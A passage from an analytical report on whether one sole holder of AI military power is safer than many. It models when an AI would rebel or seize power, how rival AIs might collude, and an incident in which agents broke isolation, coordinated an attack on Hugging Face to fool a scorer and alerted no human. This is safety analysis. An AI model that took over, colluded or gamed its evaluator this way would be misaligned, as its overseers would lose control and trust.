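| 30% | 20% | 15% | none, even a perfect AI falls short |
| 90% | 20% | 15% | 85% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 41% | none, even a perfect AI falls short |

Someone who thinks the spread of AI military power will almost certainly end in disaster should prefer a sole holder even if its AI will probably betray it, while someone who thinks spread is fairly safe should accept a sole holder only if its AI is almost perfectly aligned. The last row's value of *h* comes from counting any permanent rule by a small group as a catastrophe.

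All four numbers have to cover the same period. The two rival powers in the earlier example, at 0.1% a year each, face a 2% risk over a decade but 18% over a century. With the earlier rough figures of 1.5% for *t* and 4.6% for *h*, concentration cannot be less risky than having those two rivals over a decade, but over a century it can be if *m* is below 13%. This is because most of *t* comes at the start, while the risk from spread builds up slowly. The risk from the holder's AI may build up too, especially if new versions keep replacing old ones. A 1% yearly risk adds up to an *m* of 26% over 30 years. To stay within 26% over a century, the yearly risk can be at most about 0.3%.

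A target of 26% isn't sensible either, because at that point concentration becomes as bad as an alternative that ends in catastrophe half the time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares a powerful AI that might seek power to a stored virus that could kill almost everyone. Engineers made bridges and planes safe by learning from collapses and crashes. Nobody could learn that way if such a virus escaped, so Carlsmith thinks storing it would require far higher standards than people now apply to almost anything.

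### Risks that move together

Multiplying the three terms is valid only if the risks are independent, or if each number was estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps went well. The risks probably aren't independent, since a race makes both war and loss of control more likely, as Rendall and colleagues warn.

Suppose there is an even chance of a fierce race, in which *t* and *m* are both 35%, or a calm one, in which both are 5%. Each averages 20%, so if they were independent, the chance of avoiding both disasters would be 64%. The true figure is 66%, because war and misalignment tend to occur together, which leaves more futures with neither. A worse mistake than assuming independence would be to estimate *m* from a careful developer in calm conditions and apply that 5% to whoever wins the race, which would give 76%.

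Carlsmith warns of a related mistake in his own 2021 estimate, which multiplied six probabilities to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they may set the probabilities of the later ones too low. Similarly, someone estimating *m* has to picture a developer that has just beaten every rival, including any shortcuts it took to do so.

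The formula also holds *s* fixed. But better alignment methods would make both the holder's AI and many rival AIs safer, so progress on *m* would usually lower *s* too.

### When some catastrophes are worse than others

The formula counts all catastrophes as equally bad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar simplification in its model of an AI race, in which states consider being overpowered by a rival as bad as nuclear war or AI takeover. The paper calls this probably unrealistic, since states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs.

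The most important difference between catastrophes may be whether humanity can recover. Survivors of a ruinous war might rebuild over centuries, but a permanent tyranny or a lasting loss of control to AI is by definition irreversible. Suppose a permanent catastrophe counts as 1 and a recoverable one as 0.5. With the original numbers, the expected harm from conflict on the way to a sole holder is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. Misuse adds 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.12, and misalignment adds 0.68 × *m*. The highest acceptable *m* then depends on whether the catastrophe brought by spreading AI military power would be permanent or recoverable.

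| Catastrophes under spread | Expected harm from spread | Highest permitted *m* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All recoverable | 0.25 | 4% |
| Half recoverable, half permanent | 0.375 | 23% |
| All permanent | 0.5 | 41% |

If every catastrophe under spread is recoverable and counts for less than 0.4, no AI is good enough. This could happen if the main danger were wars and plagues that left many survivors. Herd worries mostly that one of many projects will build a superintelligence that nobody controls, and so would put most of *s* in the permanent category.

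The bar is far stricter if the alternative is to build no such AI at all. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth that AI might bring. The planner accepts a risk of about 0.0028%, or 1 in 36,000, in one case where extra wealth soon stops adding much to people's welfare, and a much larger risk if it keeps adding a lot. A 26% bar therefore depends on the claim that no option better than spread is available.

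### Why the same AI is more dangerous with the only army

How likely an AI is to turn on its holder depends partly on how likely it is to succeed. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, continued cooperation at 0.6 and a failed takeover at 0. The expected value of an attempt equals its chance of success, so the AI rebels only if that chance exceeds 60%.

In a world with other armies and other AIs, an AI might have a 30% chance of rebelling successfully, and it would cooperate. If it commanded the only army, that chance might be 90%, and it would rebel, even though its training and values were the same. The holder might have years of records showing perfect behaviour, all from a time when the chance of success was too low for the AI to rebel.

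In a later essay, Carlsmith lists the conditions an AI must meet before it seeks power in this way. It must make plans, act on them consistently and consider plans that involve going rogue. It must also care about results in the world, over a long enough period for the power to be useful. Carlsmith thinks developers will build AIs like this by default, because people want assistants that can run a company or carry out a long project.

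The AI must also prefer its best rogue plan to its best alternative. This depends on its chance of success and on four attitudes:

- *Satisfaction* is how much it likes the best option that doesn't involve going rogue.
- *Ambition* is how much it wants the power.
- *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get the power.
- *Failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

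Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She might refrain because she likes her job, doesn't want the money enough to live on the run, thinks stealing is wrong, or fears prison.

Changing these attitudes changes the 60% threshold.

| Case | Chance of success above which the AI rebels |
| --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 60% |
| Cooperation is worth 0.9 | 90% |
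| Failure is worth −1 | 80% |
| Dislike of the methods cuts the value of success to 0.7 | 86% |
| Dislike of the methods cuts the value of success to 0.5 | never rebels |
| Cooperation carries a 50% chance of shutdown, which is worth 0 | 30% |

The last row shows how a nervous holder can make rebellion more likely, because an AI that expects its holder to switch it off has less to lose by rebelling. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds two kinds of AI that don't rebel even when they expect to be switched off. A sufficiently short-sighted AI doesn't value the future enough to fight for it, and a fully aligned AI accepts shutdown however likely it is.

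A decisive strategic advantage removes most of these protections. If success is nearly certain, fear of failure hardly deters the AI. If the AI also has many routes to power, it can probably find one that its scruples allow. An AI that refuses to kill might still take control of the factories and the communications network. The AI's choice then depends mainly on how much it prefers having power to not having it. At a 99% chance of success, an AI with no inhibitions cooperates only if it values cooperation at more than 0.99, on a scale where a failed takeover is 0 and a successful one is 1.

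Carlsmith thinks it "disturbingly plausible", but far from certain, that the first superintelligence will have such an advantage if progress is very fast. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and people could use them to guard against the superintelligence. Whether several AIs would restrain one another or join forces is a separate problem.

#### Whether the AI would want the power

The calculation assumes that the AI values a takeover more than cooperation. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that arguments for this often show only that power would help an agent reach many different goals, not that the agent would pursue power at any cost. More money would help Thorstad with almost everything he wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that most people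 don't try to rule the world, partly because they find the idea unappealing and not only because they would fail.

If an AI dislikes ruling as such, it may value a successful takeover less than cooperation, in which case it wouldn't rebel however likely it was to succeed. This answers the argument about many routes to power, since the dislike applies to every route. But the AI would have to keep that dislike in a position no AI has held. Thorstad shows that the case for expecting rebellion is incomplete, which is a reason not to put *m* near 100%. The holder needs evidence that *m* is low, and showing that the case is incomplete doesn't provide it.

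#### How much the AI must care about people

Giving an AI more power can also mean that it must care more about people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and an AI dividing a fixed stock of resources. An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them as well off as before only while it needs their work or they can harm it. The value of their work to the AI, plus the harm they could do to it, must exceed the value to the AI of the share of resources people need.

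Suppose people need 10% of the resources. If the AI would lose 20% of its output without their work, a bargain is possible. If automation cuts that loss to 5%, and people can destroy only another 2%, the AI does better by refusing to share them. An army that nobody can resist removes most of people's ability to inflict losses, and robots remove most of the need for their work.

Once the leverage is gone, people depend on the AI's care for them. Mohseni measures care from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the AI values only its own goal and 1 means that it values only human welfare. If people still need 10% of the resources, the formula gives these minimum levels:

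| AI's output per unit of resources | Minimum care required |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 |

The more an AI can do with resources, the more it gives up by leaving some to people. An AI with a care level of 0.8 might be good enough at an output of 10 but certainly isn't at 100. So *m*, the chance that the AI falls short, can rise as the AI becomes more capable even if its values stay the same.

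The individual numbers depend on the units used to measure the two sides' payoffs. The climb towards 1 doesn't depend on the units, but it requires that the AI always want more resources. Mohseni acknowledges that this premise could be false. An AI whose goals are easy to satisfy might leave people alone. If AI made people's resources more productive as fast as it improved its own output, people at the third level would need only 1% of the resources instead of 10%, and the minimum would be 0.61 instead of 0.94.

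If the AI has no goals of its own and does what its owners want, the owners take its place in the model. The care level then measures how much they care about everyone else, and the shortfall belongs in *h*.

### Whether small errors in values become large losses

Many people who expect AI to turn out badly believe in *value fragility*, the claim that an unchecked, powerful agent with slightly wrong values will produce a world that is nearly worthless by the right values. If this is true, an AI that commands the only army must have almost exactly the right values.

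*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction. Each of two trains can go straight or turn, and if both turn, they crash.

| Setting | Value to humans | Value to the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
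| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The AI agrees with humans about three settings out of four. The harm from the fourth depends on how hard the AI pursues what it values. One standard model gives each setting a probability proportional to e^(*k* × value), where *k* measures the strength of the pursuit. With *k* at 0, the AI chooses at random and crashes the trains 25% of the time. At 1 the figure is 31%, so a weak AI with this flaw looks only a little clumsy. The figure rises to 70% at 10 and over 99% at 50.

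Twenty switches would have more than a million settings, and a single wrong value could have the same effect. Cross and colleagues prove that if humans consider no setting perfect, any error rate that allows even one wrong value also allows a catastrophic AI. If the possible states of the world vary continuously, as positions in space do, such an AI can exist at any permitted error rate above zero.

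An AI that cares about all the right things can still do badly if it gives them the wrong weights. In another of their examples, a restaurant AI values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may spend the whole budget on the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic values can pass a strict check, not how often training would produce them. Their example for the continuous case takes the correct values and adds a narrow spike at the worst possible outcome. They admit that this example isn't very natural, and that an AI that passes a strict check will probably be well aligned.

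Small errors are also harmless if they are small for every plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a simple proof. Suppose the AI's score for every possible plan is within 0.05 of the correct score. The AI may overrate its chosen plan by 0.05 and underrate the best plan by 0.05, so its choice is at most 0.1 worse than the best. The railway AI does not meet this condition, because its error about the crash is the largest possible. However, testers can check only some plans, and a strong AI searches for the plans it scores highest, which would include any that it badly overrates.

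One could also build an AI that doesn't search so hard for the best option. A *quantiliser* picks at random from some top fraction of its options instead of always taking the one it ranks first. If one option in a million is disastrous but wrongly ranked first, an AI that always takes its top option will choose it, while a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. That restraint is a disadvantage in a military race, so a state that wants to overpower its rivals will be tempted to use an AI that searches harder.

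### What obedience and good values each require

Value fragility is most dangerous in an AI with good values, because its holder can't overrule it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, published shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith accepts that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would probably produce a nearly worthless world. He concludes that nobody should build an AI meant to run the future without correction, and that developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely.

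An obedient AI has to refuse to go rogue, which means accepting shutdown and correction and not taking power that nobody gave it. It doesn't have to share human values exactly, and its reasons for refusing can be strange. Carlsmith compares such an AI to software that recognises pictures of cats. That software can be reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes no person would make. The AI likewise has to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

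This works best if the AI's rules apply to its actions rather than to their long-term results. Someone who thinks lying is wrong doesn't usually tell one lie today to prevent five tomorrow. An AI with a similar attitude to obedience would follow an order to shut down now, even though it couldn't obey any orders afterwards. An AI that tried to maximise its total obedience over time would have a reason to resist shutdown.

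But people also want AIs to achieve difficult long-term goals, and those goals conflict with the rules. Carlsmith's example is an AI told to make money without breaking the law. The law rules out some of the most profitable plans, so a determined AI has a reason to look for one that is almost as bad but technically allowed. The problem is harder in the military case, where a sole holder might order its AI to make sure that no rival ever rearms. That goal has no end date, and more power would always help achieve it. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs smarter than people, with alien motives, to turn down chances to seize power. His optimism depends partly on limiting those chances, but a sole holder's AI would have more of them than any other AI.

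Giving an AI good values is harder than making it obedient, but an AI with good values could protect people from its holder. Suppose *s* is 50%, *t* is 20%, and such an AI would refuse enough bad orders to reduce *h* from 15% to 2%. The highest permitted *m* then rises from 26% to 36%. If developers could build an obedient AI with an *m* of 10%, the AI with good values would be safer only if its own *m* were below 22%. Nobody knows how much harder it would be to get the values right, but if value fragility is true, the difference in *m* could easily be more than 12 percentage points.

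Carlsmith points out that even an AI with perfect long-term values would have reasons to take over the world. If it never gave up control, that would be a catastrophe as defined here, even if the AI governed well, because the definition includes people permanently losing control to AI. Anyone who prefers this kind of AI has to reject that part of the definition or build an AI that gives power back.

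Obedience doesn't fully avoid value fragility. A holder whose own values are slightly wrong could order an obedient AI to pursue them with the same force. This would be the holder's error, so it would count towards *h*. The holder could still notice the results and change the order, but some would not, as the history of rulers who punish honest advisers suggests.

### A published estimate

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares attempts by one nation to gain control with attempts to share power.

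| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance it avoids existential catastrophe | Chance of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control by one nation | 2/3 | 1/4 | about 17% |
| Power shared among nations | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

The remaining 58% is existential catastrophe, which the essay defines as humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The essay gives the attempt at control the worse odds because the leader would cut corners on safety and might misuse its power.

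If *t* is 20% and *h* is 15%, the 1/4 implies that *m* is about 63%, because 0.68 × 0.37 is 0.25. Taken at face value, the 3/4 means that *s* is 25%, and with the same *t* and *h*, no AI would be good enough to make concentration safer.

However, the 3/4 averages over "multipolar" stories in which several powers stay independent and others in which they don't, so it isn't an estimate of the risk from spread. In one of the essay's stories, the nuclear powers move all advanced AI development into a single complex of data centres, inspect one another and build one superintelligence that serves all their governments. In another, a state caught building superintelligence in secret has to join such a project. A coalition with an AI that nobody else can resist is a sole holder in the sense used here. Other stories keep several powers apart. In one of these, rivals deter each other by sabotage until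 they sign a treaty. The essay gives no separate figure for independent rivals.

The figures also leave out much of what *t* covers, because a reader persuaded the essay's author that global nuclear war isn't an existential catastrophe. Nations may also be more likely to share power when they already trust one another, in which case part of the gap between 1/4 and 3/4 comes from that trust and would remain if a hostile leader changed its plan. The estimate is more useful as an argument for a joint project than as evidence for or against having many armed rivals.

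### What such numbers can do

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on figures like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished 2026), they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting past cases, as car insurers do with accidents, or by calculating from a trusted theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. No past case resembles losing control of a superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, are no guide to the odds. Nobody has a trusted theory for AI either. That leaves personal judgement, and a guess written as a percentage looks like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor say such figures "launder vague intuitions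 and fears through a facade of quantification". They think guesses are a poor basis for restrictions, because governments have to justify restrictions to the people who bear the burden.

They don't accuse forecasters of dishonesty or object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a project that collects expert forecasts about AI. Carlsmith's estimate shows they have a point. He called his 5% unstable, and about a year after publishing it he raised it to more than 10%.

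The objection applies fully to the 26% limit. Suppose *s* could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and *t* and *h* anywhere from 5% to 30%. The results then range from no AI being good enough to an *m* of 67% being acceptable. A government that announced a limit of 26% would be presenting its choice of guesses as a safety standard.

Readers can still use the formula to find contradictions in an argument without measuring the risks. Concentration can be safer only if *s* is greater than *t* + *h* − *th*, the combined risk of war and misuse. Someone who believes that *t* is 20% and *h* is 15% must therefore believe that *s* is above 32% to argue that concentration is safer, however good the AI is. An advocate who describes the race as very dangerous and absolute power as corrupting, but calls rivalry between a few states only moderately risky, can't justify concentration by promising a better AI.

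It also shows which disagreements are worth settling. In the original example, raising *s* by one percentage point raises the permitted *m* by about 1.5 points, while raising *t* or *h* by one point lowers it by about 0.9. Evidence about the danger of spread therefore changes the permitted *m* most. Evidence that the holder's AI would have an easy path to power doesn't change that limit, but it raises *m* itself, which makes the limit harder to meet.

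## Whether dividing power among several AIs lowers the requirement

Part of *s* comes from misaligned AIs, so worse alignment raises the risk in a divided world as well as under a sole holder. Which risk rises more depends on how many misaligned AIs it takes to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose five holders each rely on a different AI, all equally strong, and each AI has an independent 5% chance of being misaligned. If one misaligned AI is enough for a catastrophe, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the others can contain one or two misaligned AIs but not three, the risk is about 0.12%. If instead any flaw is shared by all five, they are either all aligned or all misaligned, and the risk is 5%, as with a single AI.

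| Arrangement | Risk if each AI has a 5% chance of misalignment | Highest chance per AI that keeps the risk at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI | 5% | 1% |
| Five AIs, one bad AI is enough | 23% | 0.2% |
| Five AIs, it takes three bad ones | 0.12% | 10.6% |
| Five AIs with the same flaw | 5% | 1% |

Dividing power can make the requirement on each AI ten times looser or five times stricter, or leave it where it was.

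It can also reverse the comparison with a sole holder. Suppose *t* is still 20% and *h* is still 15%, and wars and attacks by people give the divided world a 30% risk of catastrophe, not counting misaligned AIs. With perfectly aligned AIs, the divided world is slightly safer, avoiding catastrophe 70% of the time compared with 68% for a sole holder. If each AI has a 5% chance of being misaligned, the sole holder's figure falls to 65%. The divided world's figure is still about 70% if it takes three misaligned AIs to cause a catastrophe and 66.5% if all the AIs share a flaw, but only 54% if one misaligned AI is enough. In that last case, concentration is safer once each AI's chance of misalignment exceeds about 0.7%.

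If a catastrophe requires at least three of five AIs to be misaligned, dividing power among them lowers the risk only if each AI is more likely to be aligned than misaligned. If each independently has an 80% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least three are is 94%, which is higher than the 80% risk from a single AI.

### How AIs might restrain one another

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could safely use superintelligent systems without trusting any of them, provided the systems could not collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he recounts discussing the idea around 1990 with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who urged him to publish it. That essay reprints his list of conditions that make collusion easy or hard. The last column gives this report's judgement of how the list applies to AIs that run rival armies.

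| | Collusion is easy | Collusion is hard | Rival armies' AIs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of AIs | Few | Many | Few |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Partial collusion may be enough |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different or opposed | Similar training, opposed orders |
| Communication | Free | A few narrow channels | Hard to rule out |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hidden | Repeated, partly visible |

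Drexler's arrangement is different because one organisation designs the whole system. One AI might propose an air-defence plan, and four others, trained differently and rewarded for finding faults, would review it with no way to contact one another. People would then make the decision. Suppose a trap hidden in the plan survives only if none of the four reviewers reports it. If each independently has a 50% chance of not reporting it, the trap survives about 6% of the time.

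A sole holder could use this method too, by buying AIs from several developers and having them check each other's work. Five countries, on the other hand, could all run copies of the same model. Dividing power among AIs is therefore a separate choice from dividing it among holders, and Drexler's argument supports dividing it among AIs much better.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Robin Hanson points out that people have long used institutions such as trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with strangers. He thinks AIs need only be similar enough to people to use the same institutions, whatever their values.

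Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop a legal version of this in the *Virginia Law Review*. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, so that people and AIs could make many small deals that benefit both. Suppose trade is worth 1 a year to an AI, and the AI values each year's trade at 0.9 times the previous year's. All future trade is worth 10, so the AI would lose by ending it to seize something worth 6. But if automation halved the value of human work, future trade would be worth only 5, and the AI would gain from the seizure. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen, and regard these rights as a foundation for further rules.

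AIs could also have laws that protect only AIs. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, objects that AIs could coordinate with each other and leave people out.

### Whether misaligned AIs would cooperate

Herd objects that more projects mean more chances of a misaligned superintelligence, which corresponds to the 23% case. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he also doubts that several nearly equal AIs would last, because each AI would advise its leader to sabotage the others. The only lasting pair he finds fairly plausible is the United States and China, with nuclear deterrence protecting each from sabotage.

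Herd's objection is strongest if a single AI could do irreparable harm before the others reacted, which depends on whether defences can keep up with new weapons. Cotra worries that rival armies' AIs might join forces against both governments, which could happen even if defences do keep up. She expects developers to train these AIs in broadly similar ways, and thinks they might cooperate even if they had different goals.

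AIs with different aims might still join in a takeover. Suppose two military AIs each want as much of the world's resources as possible, and each gets 20% by staying loyal. A joint takeover has a 70% chance of success, after which they would split everything equally. Each can expect 35% from the plot, so both gain by joining.

But the plotters, like rival states, have a commitment problem. Either could report the other to its government, or seize everything once the plot succeeds. If a betrayed AI gets nothing, the plot is worth joining only when the chance of betrayal is below 43%. People could raise that chance by promising to reward an AI that exposes a plot, if the AI believed the promise.

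If Anyone Builds It suggests that AIs could avoid having to trust each other's promises by merging, or by building one successor to pursue a combination of their goals. Nobody knows whether this would work. Each AI would have to verify that the successor shared its goals, which is a version of the alignment problem that people have not solved.

Competition can also make each AI less reliable. Cotra notes that keeping several companies level would stop any of them becoming too powerful, but a tighter race leaves less time for alignment. If the race raised each AI's chance of misalignment from 5% to 10%, the risk with five AIs would rise from 23% to 41% if one misaligned AI were enough to cause a catastrophe. If it took three, the risk would rise from 0.12% to 0.86%, still far below the 5% for a single AI developed without the added time pressure.

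### Whether AIs from different makers share flaws

The 0.12% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs become misaligned independently. If each AI's 5% includes a 1% chance of a flaw common to all five, the chance that at least three are misaligned rises to about 1.1%, nine times as high.

Researchers have no misaligned superintelligences to study, so the evidence comes from the ordinary mistakes of current models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made in forecasting the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The errors may be correlated because the models have similar architectures and learned from similar human feedback and much the same public internet. Some models may also have seen some of the answers in training, which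 would make the result harder to interpret.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors agree more when the models share a developer or base architecture, which is a reason to buy from different developers. But the paper also found that errors agree more among more accurate models, so the benefit may shrink as AI improves.

If two AIs each have a 5% chance of being misaligned and the chances are independent, the chance that both are misaligned is 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.8, it is about 4%. In Cotra's scenario, a correlation that high would make rival armies' AIs almost as dangerous as one AI commanding both armies. No experiment has shown that misalignment is so strongly correlated, and two models can make the same forecasting error without sharing an aim.

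A more direct reason to expect shared misalignment is that its suspected causes, such as training that rewards the wrong behaviour, are not limited to one company's methods. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats serious misalignment in one company's model as evidence about every company's models.

Some evidence suggests that AIs would fail independently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates errors that a model makes consistently from errors that vary between attempts. Across multiple-choice questions, coding and safety tasks, the longer models reasoned, the more of their error came from variation. AIs that fail at random are unlikely to pursue the same plot. But a random failure by an AI in charge of missiles could still start a war, so this randomness is reassuring mainly if it takes several bad AIs to cause a catastrophe.

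### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

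The test accidentally included impossible tasks, and agents that received them looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They turned to Hugging Face's systems for clues to how the scorer worked, not out of hostility toward the company.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. At least 19 published digital keys so others could check who had sent a message, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. Cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

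Over 90% of the 533 agents already in contact a few hours before the attack soon took part in it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. None tried to alert a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it.

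This is evidence against the idea that large numbers of agents prevent collusion. Any of the 1,200 agents could have tried to report the others, and none did. However, OpenAI had not assigned any of them to act as a critic or given them an obvious way to report. Drexler's design would do both. The agents also had similar tasks and a common interest in fooling the scorer.

The incident is much weaker evidence about AIs from different makers. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one experimental OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They were more like one AI running many times than like the AIs of rival states. No agent had to persuade a competitor's AI to betray its owner. Agents from other companies have improvised message boards in other incidents, which suggests that they share this tendency, but not that they would conspire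 with another company's agents.

The investigation also tested whether one AI can oversee another. There was far too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was examining, and it failed to make clear that one agent's misleading submission to Hugging Face was malicious. When the investigators asked a second copy of Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the submission. The investigators found no specific evidence that Sol had lied, but couldn't rule it out. An AI reviewer from a different developer might have done better, though it could still share Sol's blind spot.

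### How many superintelligences to expect

Even if several AIs would restrain one another, the first might eliminate the others before they could restrain it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future.

They think several AIs would probably be safer for people than one. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single superintelligence would then be aligned 10% of the time, while about a tenth of a large population of AIs would be on humanity's side. People could also form coalitions with some of the AIs, as small states do with larger ones.

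This requires many AIs with independent chances of being aligned. With only five, there is a 59% chance that none is aligned. It also requires that a minority of aligned AIs can protect people from the majority. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people might die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, and that if such wars are likely enough, gambling on one AI could be safer.

In their model, the outcome depends on three lengths of time: how long the first AI needs to prepare an attack, how long the second needs to prepare a defence, and how far the second lags behind. The first AI wins if preparing its attack takes less time than the lag and the defence together. If an attack takes ten days to prepare and a defence takes six, a second AI that is three days behind has its defence ready on day nine, and both survive. If it is five days behind, its defence isn't ready until day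 11, and the first AI wins.

Today's leading AI companies are a few months apart. If AIs could prepare attacks and defences in days, that lag would almost guarantee a single winner. In one example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities on roughly these assumptions and get at least a 92% chance of a single superintelligence. Their model assumes that both AIs take the same time to develop, so the length of that time doesn't affect the result.

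More resources may help the defender. Suppose a computer system has ten weaknesses, and the attacker finds one at random. The attack works 90% of the time if the defender has repaired only one weakness, but 10% of the time if the defender has repaired nine. More developers would also help by shortening the lag, but they would add to the opportunities for misalignment that worry Herd.

The model assumes that the AIs seek power and leaves out people's ability to detect and disable them. The result would change if a government could shut down the first AI during its ten days of preparation.

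### When safety makes an AI weaker

When AIs compete, an AI also has to be strong enough to resist misaligned ones. In the example with a three-day lag, suppose the defender makes its AI more trustworthy by having people approve its plan, which takes two days. The defence is then ready on day 11 instead of day 9, so the attacker wins.

Researchers call this kind of disadvantage an *alignment tax*. It can change the number of bad AIs needed for a catastrophe. Suppose aligned and misaligned AIs form opposing sides, their strengths add up, and the stronger side wins. With five AIs and a 5% chance of misalignment for each, the results are:

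| Strength of a misaligned AI compared with an aligned one | Misaligned AIs needed to win | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 3 | 0.12% |
| Twice as strong | 2 | 2.3% |
| Five times as strong | 1 | 23% |

A small, constant disadvantage does little harm. If aligned AIs are always 10% weaker than misaligned ones, it still takes three misaligned AIs to defeat the rest. A disadvantage that compounds is far more dangerous. If aligned AIs become 10% stronger every month and misaligned ones 12% stronger, a misaligned AI is about 1.54 times as strong as an aligned one after two years, and two misaligned AIs can defeat three aligned ones.

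Once a sole holder has won, it can use a slower and more cautious AI, provided it can stop new rivals from appearing. If there are several holders, none of them can do this alone. They need safety methods that barely reduce their AIs' performance, or an agreement that everyone will accept the reduction. Dividing power may therefore allow a higher chance of misalignment in each AI, but it also requires the aligned ones to keep up.

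### War between AIs and people

Misaligned AIs might not attack even if they could, because they too would lose something in a war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory of war to AIs whose aims conflict with humanity's and whose power is roughly comparable to ours. He excludes AIs so strong that they would lose almost nothing by fighting people, since they would have no reason to bargain.

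People and AIs could go to war because they disagree about who would win. Suppose people think they have a 70% chance of victory, the AIs put their own chance at 60%, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of what is in dispute by fighting. People would then accept no less than 60% of it and the AIs no less than 50%, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AIs may analyse the same information differently. Rapid progress also creates the commitment problem that a declining state faces, because people would have to trust the AIs to keep today's bargain once the AIs were stronger.

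Goldstein adds that AIs may find it harder to limit a war than human enemies do. Human enemies can follow obvious rules, such as sparing each other's cities, because each side has cities to lose. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so they may have nothing comparable to offer in return.

AIs could go to war without having a government. Goldstein imagines that they might begin with strikes against employers, then pool money and create forces to protect one another. They could also fight as loosely organised rebels in a civil war. He applies the same analysis to one superintelligence, a swarm of copies and an alliance of different AIs, so dividing power among AIs doesn't remove these causes of war.

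He suggests measuring AI capabilities better, designing AIs to analyse information more like people do, and giving AIs territory or a role in democratic politics. He would also cap improvements in AI, so that power doesn't shift too quickly for bargains to hold. A holder that capped its own AI while its rivals kept improving theirs would soon be unable to defend itself, so a cap would have to apply to every holder.

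## Testing whether an AI meets the requirement

A limit such as 26% is useful only if someone can check that the AI stays below it, whether the holder relies on one AI or several. The obvious method is to test the AI many times and count the failures.

### What a clean record proves

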